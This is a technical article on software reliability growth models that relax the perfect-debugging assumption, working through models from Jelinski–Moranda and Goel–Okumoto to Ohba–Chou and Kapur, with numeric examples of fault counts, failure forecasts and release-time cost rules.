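# Software reliability models in which repairs add new faults

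## Faults, failures and the assumption of perfect repair

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Engineers often estimate it with software reliability growth models. They record when a program fails during testing, fit a curve to the record, and extend the curve to forecast later failures. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, dates the field to the early 1970s and the work of Jelinski and Moranda, Shooman, and Coutinho. The "growth" is in reliability, which increases as testers find defects and programmers repair them.

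Most early models assume that every repair removes one defect and adds none. A program in these models starts with a finite number of defects, which testing and repair gradually eliminate. In practice, some repairs do not work and others break something that worked before, so later authors built models that relax the assumption. The central question is then whether an imperfectly repaired program ever stops failing, and how many failures to expect before it does.

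### A program with one fault

Suppose a short program gives the number of days in February. It answers 29 if the year is divisible by 4 and 28 otherwise. But century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, so February had 28 days in 1900 and 29 in 2000.

The missing exception is a fault, a defect in a program that can make it fail under some inputs. A fault exists whether or not anyone runs the program. A failure is an event in which the program's behaviour departs from what was required, as when a user enters 1900 and the program returns 29. Van Pul's *A General Introduction to Software Reliability* describes the fault as the cause and the failure as the effect. A repair is the change the programmer then makes to remove the fault.

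How often a fault causes failures depends on how the program is used as well as on its code. Lyu calls the inputs on which a fault produces a failure its "fail set". Here the fail set contains 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100 and the other century years that are not divisible by 400. A payroll office may never enter one of these years, while a genealogist may enter 1900 every day. A program's operational profile is the set of inputs it receives, with their relative frequencies. Failure rates measured in testing apply to real use only if the operational profiles in testing and real use are similar. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983), a report for the US Navy, lists this condition among the assumptions of many models.

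### Failures as a random process

The February program is predictable because it gives the wrong answer for 1900 every time. Farr explains that software failures still appear to arrive at random because users supply so many different combinations of inputs, and that the passing of time does not itself cause failures.

Software failures are usually modelled as a Poisson process. In its simplest form, failures occur at a constant average rate λ, and the counts in separate intervals are independent. The expected number of failures in t hours is λt, and the probability of exactly n failures is (λt)ⁿe^(−λt)/n!. At 2 failures an hour, the chance of an hour without any is e^(−2), or about 14%. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, compare software failures to telephone calls reaching a switchboard and taxis breaking down in a city. They use the constant rate for software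 that nobody alters, such as the program built permanently into a computer terminal.

Under test the rate should fall as programmers make repairs. In a nonhomogeneous Poisson process (NHPP) the counts in separate intervals are still independent, but the rate changes with time in a fixed way. Two functions describe it:

- The mean value function m(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t.
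- The failure intensity λ(t) is the expected number of failures per unit of time, which is the slope of m(t).

The number of failures between two times s and t has a Poisson distribution with mean m(t) − m(s), so a program tested until time t has probability e^(−[m(t+x) − m(t)]) of running for x more hours without failure. The function m(t) determines every probability in the process. Lyu prints a typical record, with 16 failures in the first 32 hours of testing and 8 in the next 40. A curve through the running total flattens, and the modeller has to choose a form of m(t) that flattens in the same way.

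### The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972

Jelinski and Moranda developed their model at McDonnell Douglas Astronautics for Navy software and parts of the Apollo program. They assumed that a program starts with a fixed number N of faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate b. The program's failure rate is then b times the number of faults left, so it stays constant between failures and drops by b at each repair.

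With N = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour, the program fails at a rate of 2 an hour until the first repair, 1.98 an hour until the second, and 0.02 an hour when one fault is left. The average wait is half an hour for the first failure and 50 hours for the last. Finding all 100 faults takes about 259 hours on average.

In practice N and b are unknown, and the analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed record most probable. Lyu reports two common problems. The estimate of N may be barely above the number of failures already seen, which makes the program look almost free of faults, or it may be infinite. Farr cites Littlewood and Verrall's exact condition for a finite estimate and explains that it amounts to the gaps between failures tending to lengthen.

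### The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979

Goel and Okumoto replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. Let a be the expected number of faults at the start and b, as before, the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. They assumed that the expected number of failures in a short interval Δt is proportional to the expected number of faults not yet detected. Farr writes this as

m(t + Δt) − m(t) = b[a − m(t)]Δt,

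plus a term that becomes negligible as Δt shrinks. Dividing by Δt and letting it go to zero gives

m′ = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0.

To solve the equation, write r(t) = a − m(t) for the expected number of faults remaining. Then r′ = −m′ = −br. A quantity that falls at a rate proportional to its own size decays exponentially, so r(t) = ae^(−bt), and therefore

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) and λ(t) = abe^(−bt).

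With a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour, the intensity starts at ab = 2 failures an hour and halves every ln 2/0.02 = 34.7 hours.

| Hours of testing | Expected failures so far | Expected faults remaining | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 34.7 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 69.3 | 75 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 13.5 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.04 |

The expected total number of failures never exceeds 100, however long testing lasts. The chance of ten more hours without a failure is about 9% after 100 hours of testing and 72% after 200.

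Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, shows that the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models have the same mean value function, and that the first becomes the second if the initial number of faults has a Poisson distribution. The failure rate in the Jelinski–Moranda model changes with each repair, but in the Goel–Okumoto model, as van Pul points out, it is a function of time alone, fixed in advance. A single faulty repair therefore cannot change the later failure rate in the Goel–Okumoto model, and an NHPP can represent faulty repairs only through their average effect.

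Both models also give every fault the same rate b, which is hardly realistic. Miller lets each fault i have its own rate λᵢ, so m(t) is the sum of the terms 1 − e^(−λᵢt). Lyu shows that the exponential curve of Goel and Okumoto is a first approximation to any such sum over a finite number of faults, which partly explains why the curve fits so many records. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, uses a more general form of the same differential equation and stresses that a mathematically valid curve does not establish that the observed counts satisfy the assumptions of an NHPP.

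Managers have used the model to decide when to stop testing. Farr gives a rule due to Okumoto and Goel, which is to stop when another hour of testing is expected to save less than it costs. If a repair costs $1,000 during testing and $10,000 after release, each fault found during testing saves $9,000. If an hour of testing costs $3,000, testing pays until the failure intensity falls to one failure every three hours. In the example above that happens after about 90 hours, with some 17 faults still in the program. If repairs have been adding faults, the true number is higher and the manager releases the program too soon.

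### Perfect debugging and how it fails

The derivation of the Goel–Okumoto model uses a − m(t) as the number of faults remaining, although m(t) counts failures. Subtracting failures from faults makes sense only if each failure leads to the removal of exactly one fault and no other change to the faults in the program. This assumption is called perfect debugging. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists it among the model's premises, describing fault removal as "instantaneous and perfect".

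Assuming that repairs are instantaneous does little harm. If a repair takes a week and the same fault causes three more failures in the meantime, the analyst can count the first failure and ignore the other three, as Farr and van Pul both suggest. The assumption that repairs are perfect is harder to defend, and Farr found it difficult to imagine a situation in which programmers achieve this. Yamada, in *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career*, gives two reasons why repairs are imperfect. Programmers make typing errors in the correction, or they misread the test results and correct the wrong thing.

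A repair can go wrong in two ways, and the February program can illustrate both. Suppose a user reports the wrong answer for 1900.

- **Incomplete repair.** The programmer adds a line that returns 28 for the year 1900. The complaint goes away, but 1800 and 2100 still give 29. The original fault is still in the program, with a smaller fail set.
- **Fault introduction.** The programmer adds a rule that century years are never leap years. Now 1800, 1900 and 2100 are all correct and the original fault has gone. But the program returns 28 for 2000, a year it handled correctly before the repair.

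After the second repair, the program still has one fault. The repair may even make the program worse, since many users are more likely to enter 2000 than 1900. If every fault has the same b, the fault count does not reflect that difference.

The assumption also affects how an analyst reads a fitted curve. In a worked example, Musa and Ackerman fit an exponential curve to 98 failures observed in 11 hours of processor time. The most likely total is 105 failures, with a 95% upper limit of 115, so about seven are still to come. Because they allow for corrections that are "possibly imperfect", their total is a number of failures rather than faults. An analyst who reads the seven as the number of faults left in the program is assuming perfect debugging.

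### Finite-failure and infinite-failure models

Lyu classifies models by how m(t) behaves as t goes to infinity. In a finite-failure model, m(t) approaches a finite limit, as in the Goel–Okumoto model, where the limit is a. In an infinite-failure model, m(t) grows without bound. This happens when the failure rate is constant, but it can also happen when the rate falls. In the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto, the failure intensity approaches zero, but slowly enough that m(t) still grows without bound.

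If debugging is perfect, each fault causes at most one failure, because the repair that follows removes it. There can then never be more failures than faults, so an infinite series of failures requires infinitely many faults at the start. Miller allows for infinitely many faults, either as a description of physical reality or as a convenient approximation when the number is finite but large.

Without perfect debugging, that bound disappears. Suppose the programmer of the February program misunderstands every complaint and rewrites the help text each time. The program never has more than one fault, but if that fault causes 0.02 failures an hour, then m(t) = 0.02t, which grows without limit and reaches about 175 after a year of continuous running. The result is the same if each repair removes its fault but adds another with the same rate. The terms "finite-failure" and "infinite-failure" therefore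 refer to the number of failures, and an infinite-failure model can describe a program that never has more than one fault at a time.

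## The first models of failed and harmful repairs, 1973 to 1983

Between 1973 and 1983, several authors dropped the assumption of perfect debugging. Some let the failure rate vary randomly, while others counted faults and changed how a repair affects the count. Most of the fault-counting models depend on one number, the net removal per repair, k = p − β. The removal probability, p, is the chance that a repair removes its target fault, and the introduction rate, β, is the expected number of new faults per repair. If every ten repairs remove nine target faults and add one new fault on average, then k = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

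### Littlewood and Verrall's random failure rates

Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, replaced the Jelinski–Moranda model's equal drops in failure rate with a series of random failure rates. Their analysis uses only the times between failures and ignores the program's internal structure, so it contains no fault count.

Between failures i−1 and i, the program has a failure rate λᵢ that nobody can observe directly. The model gives λᵢ a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with shape α and average α/ψ(i). The function ψ(i) describes the programmer's progress. If it increases with i, the rates tend to fall. *Bayesian Inference for Littlewood-Verrall Reliability Model* states this condition exactly as P(λᵢ ≤ x) ≥ P(λᵢ₋₁ ≤ x) for every x. Low rates become more likely with each repair, but any single repair may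 raise the rate.

With α = 2 and ψ(i) = 10i hours, the chance of running t hours without failure is [ψ(i)/(t + ψ(i))]². The average wait for failure i is 10i hours, so it grows from 10 hours for the first failure to 110 for the eleventh. Yet the chance that a repair raises the failure rate also grows, from 26% at the first repair to 46% at the tenth, because the average gain from one more repair shrinks relative to the spread of the rates. These percentages are not the frequency of bad repairs, because the spread in λᵢ also reflects the analyst's ignorance of the rate, and the model draws each rate independently of the one before.

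Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, points out that the model can also describe a program that gets worse if ψ(i) is allowed to decrease. The Jelinski–Moranda model cannot describe such a program. When the gaps between failures shorten, its closest fit treats the repairs as having no effect.

The estimated failure rate, α/(t + ψ(i)), also falls while the program runs without failing. Suppose the second failure in the example comes after a wait of 30 hours. The estimate just before it is 2/(30 + 20) = 0.04 failures an hour, and just after the repair it is 2/30, or about 0.067. The estimate rises by two thirds even though the model assumes that repairs help on average, so the jump is not a sign of a harmful repair.

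The first 100 failures in this example take 50,500 hours on average, and another failure always follows. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, lists both the linear form of ψ(i) and one with i² in place of i, which lengthens the waits faster but does not end the series. Littlewood and Verrall's model is therefore an infinite-failure model, but without a fault count it cannot show whether the endless failures come from faulty repairs or from an endless supply of faults. Abdel-Ghaly compared it with rival models on many sets of real failure data and concluded that no model could be trusted to forecast failures on every project.

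### Shooman and Natarajan's balance of faults

Shooman and Natarajan (1977), in *Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models*, kept the fault count in their model but let it rise as well as fall. Program managers had told them that every debugging process generates some faults. Besides typing errors and faulty analysis, they listed corrections that work only locally, corrections that create a new fault, and detected faults that nobody corrects. They counted all of these as generated faults, although only corrections that create a new fault increase the number of faults in the program.

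Their starting point is a balance. If n(t) is the number of faults in the program, then n′ equals the rate at which new faults arise minus the rate at which programmers remove old ones. Suppose testers detect r faults a month and programmers attempt one repair for each. They remove pr faults and add βr, so

n′ = βr − pr = −kr.

An analyst can record an incomplete repair either as no correction or as a correction plus one generated fault. Both give the same number of remaining faults. Shooman and Natarajan let failed corrections both lower the correction rate and add to the generated faults, which risks counting the same failed correction twice.

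They tried several assumptions about where new faults come from. In the table, g is the number of new faults each existing fault produces per unit of time, c is a constant correction rate, and h is the correction rate per remaining fault.

| New faults arise in proportion to | Other assumption | Equation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected or corrected | Constant detection rate r | n′ = −kr | Straight line, falling if k > 0 and rising if k < 0 |
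| Faults detected or corrected | Detection proportional to faults remaining | n′ = −kbn | Exponential decay if k > 0, growth if k < 0 |
| Faults detected times faults remaining | Constant detection and correction rates | n′ = gn − c | Growth without limit from above c/g, an ever faster fall from below it |
| Faults remaining | Correction proportional to faults remaining | n′ = (g − h)n | Exponential decay if h > g, growth if h < g |

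Shooman and Natarajan solved the equation n′ = −kbn only for programs without new faults, but the solution has the same form for any k. They rejected the versions with a constant correction rate as complete descriptions because, in those versions, if the number of remaining faults is falling, it eventually becomes negative.

The equation n′ = gn − c assumes that a change to the code may interact with existing faults and so create new ones. Repairs are therefore riskier in a program with more faults. Each correction removes one fault and adds an average of gn/c new ones, so the net number removed per correction is k = 1 − gn/c. This is zero when n = c/g, and when n is larger, the average repair adds more faults than it removes.

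In the worked example, a program starts with 100 faults. The team corrects 10 faults per person-month, and each fault present leads to g = 0.125 new faults per person-month, so the number of faults grows if it is above a threshold of 80. At the start the team generates 12.5 faults for every 10 it corrects, and after 20.8 person-months the program has 350. Managers then bring in better programmers, who correct 12.5 faults per person-month with g = 0.035. This raises the threshold to 357, so the number of faults starts to fall, but at first by only a quarter of a fault per person-month. The new programmers need about 137 person-months to bring it down to one. Including penalties for late delivery, this costs $493,740, compared with $551,600 for rewriting the program.

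The comparison favours further debugging, but with little time to spare. By the same equations, the original team would have passed 357 faults after another 0.2 person-months, less than a day for the eight people on the job. After that, the new team would also have added faults faster than it removed them. Shooman and Natarajan thought such a build-up "unthinkable" in practice, although experienced managers had told them that debugging does occasionally get out of control.

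To avoid negative counts, they combined two equations. While many faults remain, team size limits the correction rate, and n′ = gn − c. Once the number of faults falls below a critical level, corrections become proportional to the faults remaining, and n′ = (g − h)n. If managers move people to other projects too early, h falls below g and the number of faults rises again until those people return. In one of their simulations, the number falls from 100 to 25, rises to 28, and then falls without rising again.

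These models show how a finite program could become impossible to debug, but they are not evidence that any program did. Shooman and Natarajan had correction records from earlier projects but no measurements of how many faults programmers generated. They acknowledged that they could not test the models.

### Musa's fault reduction factor

Musa's execution time model of 1975 condenses the effect of all repairs into one ratio. His error reduction factor B, which later authors call the fault reduction factor, is the net number of faults removed per failure. After m failures an initial stock of a faults has shrunk to a − Bm. If each remaining fault causes failures at rate b, then

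m′ = b(a − Bm).

With B = 1 this is the equation of the Goel–Okumoto model with perfect debugging.

Suppose programmers make one repair after each failure. After m failures they have, on average, removed pm faults and added βm. The net reduction is (p − β)m, so B = p − β = k. B and k differ if some failures lead to no repair. If programmers act on only 80% of failures, B is 0.8k. They also differ if a programmer looking for one fault notices and removes others that have not yet caused a failure, and B can then exceed 1.

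Failures stop accumulating when a − Bm reaches zero, so their expected total is a/B. A program with 100 faults and B = 0.8 fails 125 times on average. Multiplying expected failures by B gives the expected number of faults, so Musa and Ackerman's forecast of seven more failures would correspond to 5.6 remaining faults if B were 0.8.

Farr lists B as a required input to Musa's model. A wrong value of B gives a wrong estimate of the number of faults, but it does not affect failure forecasts from a fitted curve, because the curve depends only on a/B and Bb.

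Farr also describes a version by Chenoweth in which B grows exponentially with execution time, probably because programmers learn as they work. The analyst either takes the initial value from a similar project or estimates it by comparing the number of corrected faults with the times of the failures. B can grow this way only for a while. If it starts at 0.8 and grows by 1% an hour, it passes 1 after about 22 hours, and every failure would then have to lead to the removal of more than one fault.

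Brooks and Motley of IBM arrived at a similar correction in 1980. In their model, programmers make repairs at the end of each test period and reintroduce a fixed fraction of the faults that testers detected. Suppose a program has 100 faults and testers have a 10% chance of finding each one on any day. In five days they find 41 on average. Perfect repairs would leave 59 faults, but if programmers reintroduce one fault for every ten they correct, 63 remain. Brooks and Motley estimated this fraction, the initial number of faults and the chance of detection from the failure counts. Farr objects that the chance of detection is unlikely to stay constant, because testers find the easy faults first. This affects the estimate because hard-to-find faults and new faults both slow the decline in failures.

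### Goel and Okumoto's Markov model

A factor such as B describes the average repair. In 1978, a year before their better-known model with perfect debugging, Goel and Okumoto instead treated each repair as a separate chance event. A program with n faults fails at rate bn. The repair after each failure removes one fault with probability p and otherwise leaves all n. No repair adds a fault, so β = 0 and k = p. The model is a Markov process because what happens next depends only on the current number of faults.

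If the program starts with N faults, then i − 1 repairs remove p(i − 1) of them on average. The average failure rate before failure i is therefore

b[N − p(i − 1)].

Tian writes φ for b and mislabels p as the probability of imperfect debugging. Yamada correctly defines p as the probability that a programmer corrects the fault. When p = 1, the rate is b[N − (i − 1)], the Jelinski–Moranda rate, and when p = 0 it is constant at bN, as it should be if no repair ever works.

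With N = 100, b = 0.02 per hour and p = 0.9, the average rate after ten repairs is 1.82 failures an hour, compared with 1.80 if debugging were perfect. The actual rate could be from 1.80 to 2.00, depending on how many of the ten repairs worked. The formula gives the exact average only for the first N repairs. Its rate reaches zero after about 111 repairs and then becomes negative, but a real program may have no faults left after 105 repairs or still have some after 120.

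Each fault needs 1/p repair attempts on average, so the average total is N/p, or 111 failures. Removing every fault takes 1/p times as long as with perfect debugging, or about 288 hours instead of 259. Failed repairs alone therefore delay the removal of the last fault but cannot prevent it as long as p is above zero.

The formula also has an awkward property. It can be rearranged as

b[N − p(i − 1)] = pb[N/p − (i − 1)],

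which is the Jelinski–Moranda rate for a program with N/p faults, each causing failures at rate pb. A program with 100 faults and 90% successful repairs has the same sequence of average rates as a perfectly repaired program with 111 slightly less active faults. Tian accordingly describes the model's parameters as a reinterpretation of Jelinski and Moranda's.

Yamada later kept the same probability p that a repair succeeds, but assumed that each successful repair multiplies the failure rate by a constant between 0 and 1. Because this assumed rate never reaches zero, failures continue forever even if every repair succeeds (p = 1).

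### Kremer's birth–death process

In Goel and Okumoto's model, the number of faults can only fall or stay the same. Kremer (1983), in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*, observed that many earlier models were special cases of a death process, a random count that falls one step at a time. Kremer extended this to a birth–death process, in which the number of faults can also rise by one. The extended model covers imperfect repairs, new faults and a failure rate per fault that can change with time.

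A birth is not quite the same as the introduction of a fault. A repair that removes one fault and adds another, like the second one to the February program, leaves the total unchanged. Let d be the chance that a repair lowers the total by one and u the chance that it raises it by one. If each repair adds at most one fault, and does so independently of whether it removes the old one, then

d = p(1 − β) and u = (1 − p)β.

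On average, each repair lowers the total by d − u = p − β, which again equals k. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a repair lowers the total with probability 0.81, raises it with probability 0.01 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.18.

The expected stock follows from what happens in a short interval Δt. A program with n faults fails with probability bnΔt, and the repair then lowers the count by k on average. The expected change is therefore −kbnΔt. Averaging over all possible values of n gives an equation for the expected number of faults E(t):

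E′ = −kbE, so E(t) = ae^(−kbt).

If b varies with time, the integral of b up to time t replaces bt in the exponent. With a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour, the expected stock after 100 hours is as follows.

| Net removal per repair, k | Expected faults after 100 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 36.8 |
| 0 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 149 |

When k = 0, the program continues to average two failures an hour, and when k is negative, the average rises. The chance that a particular program still runs out of faults needs a separate calculation.

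The average of n follows a simple equation because every rate in the process is proportional to n. If births also depended on interactions between faults, as Shooman and Natarajan proposed, the equation for the average of n would contain the average of n², whose own equation would contain the average of n³, and so on without end.

Even in the simple case, the average does not determine reliability. Imagine two groups of programs with two faults on average. In one group every program has exactly two, while in the other half the programs have none and half have four. With b = 0.02 per hour, the chance of 50 hours without a failure is 14% in the first group and 51% in the second. A reliability forecast therefore needs the probability of every possible number of faults. Writing Pₙ for the probability of n faults, the equations are

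Pₙ′ = ub(n − 1)Pₙ₋₁ + db(n + 1)Pₙ₊₁ − (u + d)bnPₙ,

one for each n, and each depends on its neighbours. Kremer conceded that the price of such generality is often "mathematical intractability", but still derived usable measures of present and future reliability.

Gokhale, Philip and colleagues, in *A Non-Homogeneous Markov Software Reliability Model with Imperfect Repair*, later included both repair time and repairs that introduce several new faults. They treated Kremer's process as the special case in which repairs are instant and each adds at most one fault. Their model has no simple formula for the expected number of corrected faults, so they divided time into short steps and computed the probabilities numerically. To keep the calculation finite, they assumed that programmers never introduce more faults than they have already repaired. This assumption keeps the number of faults at or below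 its starting level, which rules out the runaway growth that Shooman and Natarajan had described.

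## Ohba and Chou's constant chance of a new fault, 1989

Kremer's equations track every possible number of faults, which makes them awkward to fit to a failure record. In *Does Imperfect Debugging Affect Software Reliability Growth?*, Ohba and Chou (1989) of IBM Japan instead extended the Goel–Okumoto model with one parameter, the chance that a repair creates a new fault. They asked whether engineers could still use models that assume repairs never add faults, even if some repairs do.

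### Deriving the curve

In this model every repair removes its target fault, so p = 1, and adds a new one with probability β. After m failures, programmers have removed m faults and added βm on average. The expected number of faults left is

r = a − m + βm = a − (1 − β)m.

Each remaining fault causes failures at rate b, so

m′ = b[a − (1 − β)m], with m(0) = 0.

The solution follows the same steps as for perfect debugging. Since r′ = −(1 − β)m′ = −b(1 − β)r, the fault stock decays exponentially as r(t) = ae^(−b(1−β)t). Substituting this into m = (a − r)/(1 − β) gives

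m(t) = [a/(1 − β)](1 − e^(−b(1−β)t)) and λ(t) = abe^(−b(1−β)t).

The expected stock is the same as the average in Kremer's process with k = 1 − β.

Counting generations of faults also gives the total, a/(1 − β). With a = 100 and β = 0.1, repairing the 100 original faults creates 10 new ones, repairing those creates 1 more, and so on. The sum 100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … is about 111. The table uses a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour.

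| New faults per repair, β | Total failures | Half-life of the intensity (hours) | Failures in first 10 hours | Failures in first 100 hours | Faults left after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 34.7 | 18.1 | 86.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 38.5 | 18.3 | 92.7 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 69.3 | 19.0 | 126.4 | 36.8 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 347 | 19.8 | 181.3 | 81.9 |

The intensity starts at 2 failures an hour whatever β is, because nobody has repaired anything yet, and at β = 1 it stays there. After ten hours the four expected counts differ by less than two failures, well within the random variation of a Poisson count, but the totals differ by a factor of ten. The totals also rise faster as β grows. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 failures, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500.

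New faults also make up a growing share of those that remain. The expected number of original faults left is ae^(−bt), as with perfect debugging, and the rest come from repairs. With β = 0.1, repairs account for 3 of the 16.5 faults left after 100 hours and 0.9 of the 2.7 left after 200. This agrees with a suggestion by Yin and others, repeated in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huang, Kuo and Lyu, 2007), that faulty repairs matter most in a mature program, where few of the original faults are left.

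Because the model is an NHPP, it understates how much the number of failures can vary. In a real program, an added fault leads to another repair, which may add another fault, so one added fault can lead to several more. If each repair adds at most one fault and β = 0.9, the total number of failures has a standard deviation of about 138. The NHPP has the same mean, 1,000, but a standard deviation of only 32. At β = 0.1 the standard deviations are 11.7 and 10.5, so the NHPP is a good substitute when repairs rarely add faults.

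### Failed repairs give the same curve

In 1990 Kapur and Garg published a model of incomplete repair. A repair removes its target fault with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, as in Goel and Okumoto's Markov model of 1978. Kapur, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time*, derive the curve by separating removals from failures. Let R(t) be the expected number of faults removed. Failures occur at rate b(a − R), and a fraction p of them lead to a removal, so

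R′ = pb(a − R), and therefore R(t) = a(1 − e^(−pbt)).

The failure intensity is b(a − R) = abe^(−pbt). Adding it up from time zero gives

m(t) = (a/p)(1 − e^(−pbt)).

This is Ohba and Chou's formula with p in place of 1 − β. A program with 100 faults fails 111 times on average whether one repair in ten fails or one in ten adds a fault. Failed repairs let some of the 100 faults cause more than one failure, whereas added faults bring the average number of different faults to 111, each causing one failure.

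The curves agree because the failure intensity depends only on how many faults remain, provided that old and new faults cause failures at the same rate. The number remaining is the same whether a repair leaves the old fault in place or replaces it with a new one. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations from failure times alone, but could do so with a log of which fault caused each failure.

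Both models are special cases of

m′ = b(a − km), with k = p − β.

When k is not zero, the solution is

m(t) = (a/k)(1 − e^(−kbt)).

Ohba and Chou set p = 1, so k = 1 − β, while Kapur and Garg set β = 0, so k = p. The equation is also Musa's, with k as the fault reduction factor B.

Kapur and colleagues also combine the two kinds of faulty repair. They assume that a repair can add a fault only if it removes the old one, and they let α be the chance that a successful repair adds a fault. Then β = αp and k = p(1 − α). They fitted this model to 136 failures recorded over 25 hours of processor time in tests of a command and control system. The estimates were a = 134, p = 0.998 and α = 0.0126. These give k = 0.986 and an expected total of 134/0.986, or about 136 failures, which is the number already observed.

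### Do ordinary models still work?

*A Software Reliability Growth Model for Vital Quality Metrics* (Subburaj, Gopal and Kapur, 2007) reports that Ohba and Chou found that conventional models give fairly accurate estimates even when repairs are imperfect. Ohba and Chou suggested that repairs may add too few faults to matter, or that ordinary estimation error may mask the effect.

The size of the effect depends on the project. Huang and colleagues fitted a model that allows new faults to the record of a database program and estimated about one new fault per 100 removed, which would hardly matter. But they also report that in Ohba and Chou's study about 14% of the removed faults led to new ones. With β = 0.14, a program that starts with 100 faults fails 116 times on average, an excess that may not be negligible.

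A better explanation for the success of ordinary models is that the fitted curve depends only on a/(1 − β) and b(1 − β), as with Musa's B, so the Goel–Okumoto model fits just as well. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' remark that imperfect debugging caused some variation in the parameter values while the models remained applicable. For the same reason, Huynh sets the equivalent of k to 1 when fitting a curve. For an analyst forecasting failures, or the chance of ten hours without one, the answer to the title question is that faulty repairs do not harm the forecast as long as β stays constant.

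The argument does not extend to counting faults. Suppose that a = 100, b = 0.02 and β = 0.5. The ordinary model fits the data perfectly with 200 initial faults, each causing failures at a rate of 0.01 per hour. After 100 hours it estimates that 74 faults remain, but the program contains only 37. Its forecast of 74 more failures is correct, but half of them will come from faults that programmers have not yet introduced.

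The error is reversed if the analyst takes the parameters from earlier projects instead of fitting the curve. With a = 100 and b = 0.02, an analyst who assumes perfect debugging will expect only 13.5 faults to remain after 100 hours. Ignoring faulty repairs can therefore make a program look better or worse than it is, depending on where the parameters come from.

Estimation error can hide this bias in a small program. In the Poisson model, a count with a mean of 116 has a standard deviation of about 11, so an analyst could easily attribute 16 extra failures to chance. With 1,000 initial faults and the same β, the expected excess is 163 failures and the standard deviation is 34. In percentage terms, more data reduces the random error but not the bias.

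Jain, Manjula and Gulati (2014), in *Cost optimization of a software reliability growth model with imperfect debugging*, compare three models on the same record of 136 failures. The Goel–Okumoto model gives 142.3 initial faults, a model with a fault reduction factor gives 136.1, and their own model, which also allows for new faults, gives 125.6. But before any change in testing conditions, their model's curve levels off at 125.6/(1 − 0.079), or about 136 failures, close to the totals from the other two.

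The disagreement is larger in *Hyper-Geometric Distribution Software Reliability Growth Model with Imperfect Debugging*, by Hou, Kuo and Chang. Their model follows the number of faults found in successive batches of tests. In one record, testers found 460 faults in 81 batches. Assuming perfect repair, the model estimates 546 initial faults. Allowing the chance of adding a fault to start high and fall over time lowers the estimate to 366.5 and the sum of squared errors from 8,181 to 6,568.

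Hou and colleagues conclude that repairs introduced about 93 faults. That figure is 460 minus 366.5, so it leaves out any faults that testers had not yet found. Their equations give about 146 faults introduced by repairs and 49 faults remaining, compared with 77 remaining in the version with perfect repair.

The better fit is weak evidence that repairs were adding faults. The fitted chance of adding a fault is 98% in the first batch and below 1% by the 31st, and few teams can have started that badly or improved that much. A chance near 100% keeps the number of remaining faults almost constant, so the model predicts a steady rate of fault discovery in the early batches. Testers who were still learning to use the system could have produced the same pattern even if every repair was perfect.

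### Repairs that remove several faults

Musa's B can exceed 1 when programmers also remove faults that have not yet caused a failure. Kapur and Garg modelled this case in 1992, and Subburaj and colleagues call it efficient debugging. They replace the probability p with a "debugging index" c, which may be greater than 1. The index has the same role as k, so the expected total number of failures is a/c. If c = 1.25, a program with 100 faults is expected to fail 80 times.

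A constant c above 1 can describe the average over most of a project, but it cannot hold to the end, because a repair to a program with one fault cannot remove more than one. Subburaj and colleagues also raise the bracketed part of the formula to a power, so the failure intensity can rise at first, while testers learn, and fall later.

They fitted this model to ten of Musa's projects and obtained values of c from 0.33 to 1.44, with five above 1. Project P17, near the top of this range, had an estimated 47 faults and 33 expected failures. P5, at the bottom, had 980 faults and about 2,970 expected failures, which Subburaj and colleagues attributed to highly imperfect debugging. However, 2,970 faults with perfect repair, each causing failures at a third of the rate, would produce the same curve, so the fit alone does not show that programmers on P5 needed three attempts to remove a fault.

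In their worked example for project P1, Ohba and Chou used the first 20 failures to predict that the intensity would reach a target of 0.0025 failures per second after 10,680 seconds and 56 failures. An engineer can check this prediction against the later failures, of which the 54th came at 10,625 seconds and the 55th at 11,175. Ohba and Chou also calculated that releasing the program after the 55th failure would leave 140 faults in it, but an engineer cannot confirm that number from the failure times.

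### When to release an imperfectly repaired program

Managers need a release date more than a fault count. Kapur and colleagues begin with the perfect debugging model and the Goel–Okumoto estimates for the 136-failure record, a = 142.32 and b = 0.1246 per hour. A repair costs $200 during testing and $1,500 after release, a difference of $1,300, and an hour of testing costs $5. Okumoto and Goel's stopping rule is to end testing when the failure intensity falls to 5/1,300 per hour, or one failure every 260 hours. This happens after 67.7 hours, at an expected total cost of $28,843.

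Kapur and colleagues let a repair fail with probability 1 − p. They start from the cost model in Xie and Yang's *A study of the effect of imperfect debugging on software development cost* (2003), which treats p as a "testing level" that managers can raise by spending more. They object that Xie and Yang use Ohba and Chou's model of new faults but discuss failed repairs, and that Xie and Yang assign the same cost to failed and successful repairs. In the corrected version, a failed repair during testing costs $110 and a successful one $200. Either costs $1,500 after release.

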